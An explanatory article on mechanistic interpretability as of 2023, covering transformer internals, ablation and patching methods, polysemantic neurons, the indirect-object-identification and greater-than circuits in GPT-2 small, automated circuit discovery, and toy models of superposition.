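# Mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and its distance from GPT-4

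## What it takes to explain a language model's behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does from its internal parts and their interactions. The field exists because nobody writes these networks by hand. Developers design the training process, and in almost every case they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). People looked inside neural networks long before the term existed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice to the 1980s and earlier, and describe how researchers around 2015 examined text-processing networks neuron by neuron and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

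The question became more pressing as language models grew. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how the network computes, and the largest models have many billions of them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the field's fullest explanations were of far smaller networks. Researchers disagreed about whether the same methods could ever work on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

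### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", such a model will probably rate "Paris" as the most likely continuation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the steps between the text and the prediction in a form suited to analysing the model's parts.

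A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose for simplicity that each of the five words here is one token. A table called the token embedding supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

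The layers come in blocks, and each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. An attention layer is a set of attention heads that work in parallel, and a head's job is to move information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the position of "in", a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at all positions so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there to the stream at "in". If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

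$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of parameters. Two other matrices produce the weights $A$. So one set of parameters governs where a head takes information from, and a different set governs what it takes and how it writes it down. A researcher can study the two separately, which is the main thing Elhage and colleagues gained by writing attention this way.

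An MLP layer processes each position separately, using neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function (a common one, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero). The result is the neuron's activation at that token, which determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

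In the Eiffel Tower sentence, an MLP layer might add something like "located in Paris" at "Tower", and a head in a later block might move it to "in". Researchers have made similar claims. Barez and colleagues use an MLP layer that retrieves facts about Paris as their example of a mechanistic finding, and they warn that such a finding can be correct but miss other ways the model reaches the same answer.

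At the end, one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, turns the final vector at "in" into logits, one score for each possible next token. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Since every part only ever adds to the stream, and leaving aside a rescaling step, the whole calculation comes to

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(\text{embedding} + \text{sum of head outputs} + \text{sum of MLP outputs})$$

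This lets a researcher read off how much each head or MLP layer contributed directly to the score for "Paris". These direct contributions don't fully explain the score, because each part computed its contribution from the output of earlier parts.

The approach goes much further for very small models. A model with no layers is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues could expand a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer into further tables, showing how an earlier token A changes the odds that C follows B. They got no further than two attention layers, and reported "much less success" with MLP layers.

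### Why the parameters are not an explanation

Anyone who has a language model's parameters can calculate any output it will give, but this does not explain how the model produces that output. Elhage and colleagues compare the situation to having a compiled program without its source code. The program runs, and the file fully specifies what it does, but not in a form that a person can follow.

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meanings. You could rotate the whole space of vectors, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with different parameters and exactly the same behaviour. Whatever explains the behaviour therefore has to be a pattern across many parameters. The stream is also crowded, because halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and all of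 them pass their results through it to an equally large number above.

Cataloguing the model's internal states doesn't solve this problem either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) points out that the space of possible states grows exponentially with the model's size, so understanding the model depends on finding components that can be understood separately.

Testing a model from the outside takes much less work and is often enough. But two models can give identical answers on every test and compute them differently, one of them through a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Sharkey and colleagues therefore define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs (a very demanding standard), or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it.

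Most research aims to explain less than a whole network. The most modest aim is to describe one part, such as what activates a certain neuron and how that neuron then affects the output. A more ambitious aim is to explain one behaviour, such as how a set of heads and neurons together complete sentences about landmarks with the right city. The most ambitious is to explain everything a network can do. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the next. A good description of a neuron leaves open which behaviours depend on it, and a complete account of the landmark sentences would not explain how the same model rhymes or translates. Even explanations of one behaviour are usually narrow. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for tracing a behaviour through a network still account for the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to handle.

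### Correlation, ablation and patching

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron represents the concept "blue". Barez and colleagues would accept the claim if the neuron is strongly active whenever the word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its activation by hand. Only the last condition shows that the model uses the neuron in that way, because the first two are correlations.

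Correlations are easy to find, as an experiment in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) illustrates. The experiment used simple classifiers to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a text contained, based on neuron activations in the language model GPT-2. Neurons selected for their sensitivity to the sense gave 91.1% accuracy, but randomly chosen neurons still gave 68.9%. Information about the sense is therefore spread widely through the network, and its presence in a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron's function is to supply it.

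Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what the network loses. In the same work, the researchers removed a group of 142 neurons tied to one sense of the test words. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.62 for that sense and by only 0.10 for the other. The reverse experiment gave a less clear result. Removing the neurons for the other sense raised perplexity by 0.55, but removing 142 random neurons lowered the same figure by 0.64. Without the random comparison, the 0.55 could have been mistaken for a real effect. Ablation can also miss a part's role, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for its removal.

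Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, to test whether that activation causes a behaviour. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves the residual stream at "Colosseum" after a middle layer. They then run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", replacing the corresponding vector at "Tower" with the saved one. If the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", the saved vector carried the information that determines the city. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else, or had already been copied to a later token. The researcher can map the route the information takes by repeating this for each layer and attention head.

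The map shows where the information is but not what the later layers do with it, and it is known to hold only for the pairs of sentences that the researcher tried. As Barez and colleagues insist, the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that somebody has identified how the behaviour comes about.

### Curve detectors, and a neuron for cats and cars

The field's working vocabulary comes from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and took most of their examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They proposed that the basic unit of such a network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. The direction can be a single neuron or a combination of several. Weights, the parameters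 that link one neuron to another, connect features into circuits that each carry out one behaviour. They also suspected that the same features and circuits recur across networks, though they called their evidence anecdotal.

Their best-supported example is a family of neurons in an early layer that detect curves. Each responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at one particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Photographs that strongly activate these neurons contain such curves, and so do images that the researchers generated from scratch to maximise the activation. The generated images help isolate the cause of the activation, because a photograph always contains other things that merely appear alongside it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already recommended generated images for that reason. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve detector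 gradually stopped responding and its neighbour in the family started to respond.

Then the researchers read the weights. The connection between a simpler, earlier curve detector and a full one is a 5 by 5 grid of numbers, and the positive numbers lie along a curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the full one. In later layers, the neurons that use the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights for a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is probably their most convincing test, since a wrong account would have been unlikely to produce a working copy. They conceded that other things might occasionally trigger the detectors, and that many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

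Some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues called these polysemantic. One in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images generated for it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each quite distinct, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle feature they share. *Feature Visualization* had shown the same neuron more than two years earlier, with foxes among its triggers, as a sign that neurons may be the wrong unit for understanding a network.

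Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them individually. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Language models turned out to have the same problem. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

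However, the number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on which features the observer treats as elementary. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes two tiny networks built by hand to classify points on a plane. In one, each first-layer neuron detects a single fact about a point, such as whether it lies to the right of the centre line, and in the other each neuron mixes both coordinates. Only the second network looks polysemantic, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees reverses this. Calling a neuron polysemantic therefore requires a list of elementary features, and no one has such a list for a language model.

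In March 2023, the field had a convincing account of some circuits in an image classifier and a substantial but preliminary understanding of language models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, had 96 layers of each type, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. That October, Bricken and colleagues still described a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer as the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". Other researchers had worked out how toy networks do modular arithmetic. The most detailed explanation of a language model that people had put to use covered how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, picks the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence.

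## How GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the model does this. As far as they knew, nobody had explained a complete behaviour of a language model in comparable detail.

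The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Every template introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the person who gives or says something. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a difference at which the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

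A person could do the task with a simple procedure: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does much the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads. (The abstract of the version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023 counts 28. The 2022 version lists 26 heads one by one, and the figures below follow that list.)

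The heads fall into seven classes. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of the twelve layers.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Marks the name as a repeat and records where it first stood |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
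| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Supplies the same information as the duplicate token heads by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
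| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

By the middle layers, the vector at the second "John" encodes that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the final word, "to". There it directs the name movers' attention away from "John", so they copy the other name into the output.

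### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues found the heads in the reverse order, starting from the output. Ordinary activation patching is too blunt for this, because every later part of the model receives the changed activation. If patching an early head changes the answer, the head may have acted on the logits directly, or it may have influenced another head that did. Their technique, path patching, changes only what one head passes to one chosen receiver. It takes four runs of the model:

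1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every activation.
2. Do the same with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats.
3. Run the original sentence again with one head's output replaced by its value from the second run, and hold every other head at its original output. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
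4. Run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it respond normally.

The resulting change in the logit difference measures how much the connection matters. The researchers averaged it over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Their first receiver was the final vector at "to", from which the model calculates the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops. These heads, called name movers, give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers took the vector at a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding, and looked at the five highest-scoring tokens. These included the name more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

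Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these two heads normally push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads hedge the prediction, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later studied 10.7 on its own, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists it as a copy-suppression head, which means it lowers the score of words that already occur in the text.

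A name mover copies whatever it attends to, so something has to keep it from attending to "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions. Path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

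They turned out to write two signals. One contains the name to avoid, and the other contains the position to avoid, whatever name stands there. To separate the two, the researchers altered the sentences by swapping or replacing names, and patched the four heads' outputs from the altered sentences into the original run. A simple sum fitted the results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

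$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

$S_{pos}$ is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the correct name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. The position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so "John" led "Mary" by nearly as much as "Mary" had led before.

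The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but write the position of the first, so earlier heads must have brought that position forward. Another round of path patching revealed two kinds of these earlier heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads usually continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's score. That would favour "went" after the second "John", but in this sentence later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

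Wang and colleagues did not work out how this second use comes about, and they skipped some checks on these early heads for lack of time. They did test what information the heads pass on. Patching in outputs with a wrong position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

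### Backup heads and the three criteria

To see whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, the researchers removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, some of which had barely contributed before, now wrote the right name into the output, and head 10.7 switched from reducing the logit difference to increasing it. The researchers labelled the eight strongest of these replacements backup name movers. Four of them resemble the ordinary name movers, while the others behave less consistently with that pattern, for example by attending equally to both names.

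"Interpretability in the Wild" guesses that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that rewards redundancy by switching off random parts of the network. Whatever the cause, ablation alone would have made the three name movers look unimportant.

Because of such surprises, Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The MLP layers ran as normal.

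**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the model's, a gap of 0.46.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. If it does, the circuit and the model should perform similarly after losing the same heads, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. There are too many sets to test them all, so the researchers tested a selection. The gap stayed small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap raised it to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The sets found by this search mixed several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. They report that the circuit fails this search,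 which was its hardest test.

**Minimality** requires every head to be needed. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Without its four S-inhibition heads, for example, the circuit has a logit difference of 0.24, and putting back 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the model's logit difference. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely cleared it, changing the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

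A comparison with a cruder circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The researchers built this circuit from 13 of the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. The gap between it and the model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete. Both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

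They also predicted from the circuit that repeating both names would cause more errors, since the model could no longer find the answer by ruling out the repeated one. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John, whose name was already repeated, lowered it to 0.4%. This is decent evidence for the algorithm, although the researchers admitted that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

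The explanation has large gaps even within this one task. It covers attention heads, because only they move information between words, and leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The MLP layers therefore do something essential that the circuit does not explain.

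The behaviour is also a tiny part of what GPT-2 small can do. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the answer, but some of them did not attend to the names. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2 small's 124 million.

### A circuit that needs its MLP layers

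The next well-known circuit in the same model filled part of that gap. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 can sensibly continue. Across 10,000 such sentences, the model gave valid end years an average of 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones. It also favours years soon after the start, and probabilities fall after 15 to 20 years, presumably because the wars and pilgrimages in its training data rarely lasted longer.

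Hanna and colleagues again used path patching, working backwards from the output. In the replacement sentence, they changed the start year's last two digits to "01". A part that normally favours years after 32 would then favour every year after 01, so the model would make more mistakes. The last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, had the largest direct effects. Seven attention heads supplied them with the start year.

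The attention heads and MLP layers have fairly clear roles. At the final position, the heads attend to "32" and write that number into the residual stream. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years after 32, and layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. The researchers identified these roles by multiplying each part's output by the unembedding. For an attention head, the start year had the highest score, and for MLP layers 9 and 10, the scores rose for exactly the later years.

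Then they fed "01" sentences to every path in the model except those in the circuit. The margin was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they instead fed "01" sentences only to the circuit, the margin fell to −36.6 points, so invalid years became more probable than valid ones.

Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. The same head can point to an earlier name in one sentence and pass on a start year in another, so a label based on one task may describe only part of what the head does.

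### Automating the search

Researchers found these circuits by hand, through many rounds of experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages. A researcher first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then decides which units to treat as the model's parts, and finally patches those parts until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the last stage. People still have to choose the task and interpret the resulting circuit.

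ACDC treats the model as a network of edges, each running from one part's output to a later part's input. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as the three-name sentence, and checks how much the model's predictions change. It usually measures this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold the researcher chooses, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher threshold therefore gives a smaller circuit.

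On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. On the name task, one run took eight minutes on a single processor and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. This run used 50 sentences from only one template.

The program also missed the negative name movers at every threshold when it aimed for a high logit difference, because removing heads that work against the answer raises that difference. With the KL divergence and a very low threshold, it found them, but the resulting circuit, with 443 of 32,923 edges, also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. Some of those may be errors and some may belong in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn that the handmade circuits probably contain unnecessary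 edges and lack important ones, so agreement with them is an imperfect test.

ACDC's score depended heavily on the choice of measure. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated edges inside the handmade circuit from those outside it, across a range of thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the name task, it scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On greater-than, the score fell from 0.85 with the KL divergence to 0.46 with the task's own measure. The 68-edge result came from a single threshold under that measure, so it is weak evidence of how ACDC would do on a behaviour whose circuit nobody knows yet.

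### How much depends on the measurement

Wang and colleagues' 87% became a standard figure for how much of a behaviour a circuit can explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the same circuit using different methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections at the specified word positions, which is closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The score was lower when they replaced activations with values from one other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every word position.

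The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some prompts scored below zero, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the whole model barely prefers either name and the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

Miller and colleagues argue that the form of ablation helps define the task. If researchers set activations to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they replace activations with averages over three-name sentences, the averages supply that part, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither method is wrong, but "87% of the behaviour" can't be interpreted without knowing which one was used.

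On sentences that repeat both names, the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* does better than the whole model, a puzzle that *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) partly explains. Wang and colleagues' circuit connects only the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates, so the extra "Mary" cannot affect them. Part of the circuit's success therefore comes from the test procedure rather than from the circuit itself. In the 2024 study, restoring ten edges from the extra "Mary" made the circuit behave much more like the model. All of the original heads still took part, which suggests that they are useful beyond the templates Wang and colleagues used.

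### How much depends on the prompt

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completes 79.7% of such sentences correctly, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The gap may be due to different test sentences or to a stricter scoring rule in the 2026 paper, since Wang and colleagues only required the model to rate the right name as more likely than the wrong one.

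GPT-2 small may not have a single method for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that begin "Mary and John" and ones that begin "John and Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, and found that the circuits grouped by sentence format. The model used different circuits for the two name orders. Head 9.9, one of the original name movers, played the same role in both but responded to different incoming signals.

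Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the sentences further. They added a third person, inserted a filler sentence, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They ran an automated search for a circuit on each version, then tested whether that circuit also worked on a related version. Of the seven pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, six transferred in one direction only and one in neither.

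Some of this may come from the search or from the model's difficulty with the three-person sentences. GPT-2 small was right on only 60.8% of them, compared with about 99% of the ordinary ones. Rai and colleagues also used their own circuits, so the experiment does not directly test the one from 2022. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an explanation of one sentence form applies to another.

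A high faithfulness score would not have revealed the problem, because a circuit can score well and still combine two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also ran the search on an even mixture of two unrelated tasks and got a single circuit that was about as faithful to each task as a circuit found for that task alone. In GPT-2 small, the two tasks were completing names and continuing repeated lists.

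*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), however, reports that on one measure of faithfulness, results for GPT-2 small did not differ significantly between templates of the name task. This can be consistent with the strong differences described above if each template has its own circuit and all the circuits score about equally well.

The circuit found by an automated search can also vary with the prompts used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined the name task and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and found that a connection's importance changes between inputs, even when calculated exactly. A search averages importance over a limited set of prompts and then applies a cutoff, so a small change in the average can determine whether a connection is included in the circuit. The paper's stability measures count all connections equally, so there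 may still be a stable core, with only the less important connections varying.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied the coarser question of which band of layers is mainly responsible for a behaviour. The network had 156 components, the same as GPT-2 small's total of heads and MLP layers. Pairs of analyses that differed only in defensible choices of method disagreed 27% of the time, even when the circuits were the same size. Randomly drawn circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the searches do pick up real structure. But the results depend enough on the analyst's choices that a single published circuit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located.

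## Small networks built to be understood

A circuit in GPT-2 small is hard to judge, partly because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Some researchers therefore turned to much smaller networks, where they had chosen the features or the task and could check an explanation against the truth. By 2023 the best-known work of this kind had produced a theory of why neurons have several meanings and a nearly complete account of a transformer that does a form of arithmetic.

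### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition was still only a suspicion when Olah and colleagues proposed it as the cause of polysemantic neurons. To find out whether a network can really represent more features than it has dimensions, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of $n$ numbers into a shorter list of $m$ numbers and then recover the original:

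$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Each entry of $x$ measures how strongly one feature is present. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed space. The network adds the biases $b$, one constant per feature, before it applies the ReLU.

The researchers generated the data themselves. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance $I_i$. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error that here gives more weight to important features:

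$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. If the features are always present, it represents the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

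Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are only 72° apart, so the features interfere with each other. If each direction has length 1 and only one feature is present, with a value of 1, then before adding the bias the network calculates 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 for each of the other two. Without the bias, the ReLU would set the negative values to 0 but leave both neighbours at 0.31, although they are absent.

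A bias of −0.31 removes this error. It also lowers feature 1 to 0.69, which the network can correct by making every direction about 1.2 long and the bias −0.45. The output is then 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. But weaker values come out too low: 0.5 becomes 0.28, and anything below 0.31 becomes 0. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias, so they presumably kept some of the overlap to make weak values more accurate.

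Errors can be much worse when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, the sum of their directions points exactly along feature 2. With the numbers above, the output shows feature 2 at 0.45 and no trace of features 1 and 3.

Interference between features matters little if they are almost never present together. When each of the five features is independently present 5% of the time, all five are absent in 77% of cases, exactly one is present in 20%, and two or more are present in only about 2%. If each were present half the time, two or more would be present in 81% of cases, which would make the pentagon useless.

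### From a few clean features to many overlapping ones

The general explanation is a trade-off between representing more features and keeping them apart. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this version overlap never pays, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes the calculation. When only one feature is present, at full strength, the loss becomes

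$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i))^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

Negative overlap now costs nothing, and a negative bias can make a small positive overlap free as well.

Two features can share a single dimension as an opposite pair, one positive and the other negative, and the network recovers either perfectly when the other is absent. If each is present 5% of the time, they collide in 0.25% of cases, whereas leaving one out would cause an error in 5%. As features become rarer, collisions fall with the square of the frequency, while the benefit of representing a feature falls only in proportion to it.

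Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension, across a range of sparsities and with one feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the other. The best arrangement changed abruptly between ignoring that feature, giving it the whole dimension, and storing the two in opposite directions. They compare this to a phase change, such as water freezing.

They then gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

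$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature scores 1 if it shares its direction with no other feature. As the features became sparser, the scores clustered at values that correspond to particular shapes instead of falling smoothly.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
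| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The same shapes turn up in the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel each other would arrange themselves on a sphere. These tidy shapes depend on the features being equal and independent. When some features often occurred together, the network tended to put them at right angles, and it put features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

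Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so the exact boundaries are a poor guide to networks of other designs.

### A small network imitating a larger one

Another experiment required the network to calculate with features, not just store them. It had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, a solution in which each neuron serves one feature needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. Every neuron served a single feature when features were common, but when each feature was present 0.1% of the time, every neuron served many and the network still calculated useful approximations.

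At intermediate sparsities, a single network contained both kinds of neuron. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Neurons in language models often look similar, with one obvious meaning at their strongest activations and a jumble of others at weaker ones.

The researchers hypothesized from this that the large networks people use are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The imagined larger network has a neuron for each feature. The real one does roughly the same calculation with fewer neurons and makes occasional errors when features interfere with each other.

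Some mathematics supports this. A space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. A network can't use all of them, because it also has to distinguish features that are present together. A result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that $n$ features, each present with probability $p$, need a number of dimensions at least proportional to $n\,p \log(1/p)$. For a million features that each occur once in 10,000 tokens, this expression is about 900. The constant of proportionality is unknown, and a ReLU layer is a weaker decoder than the methods the theorem covers, but the figure shows why rare features might fit into surprisingly few dimensions.

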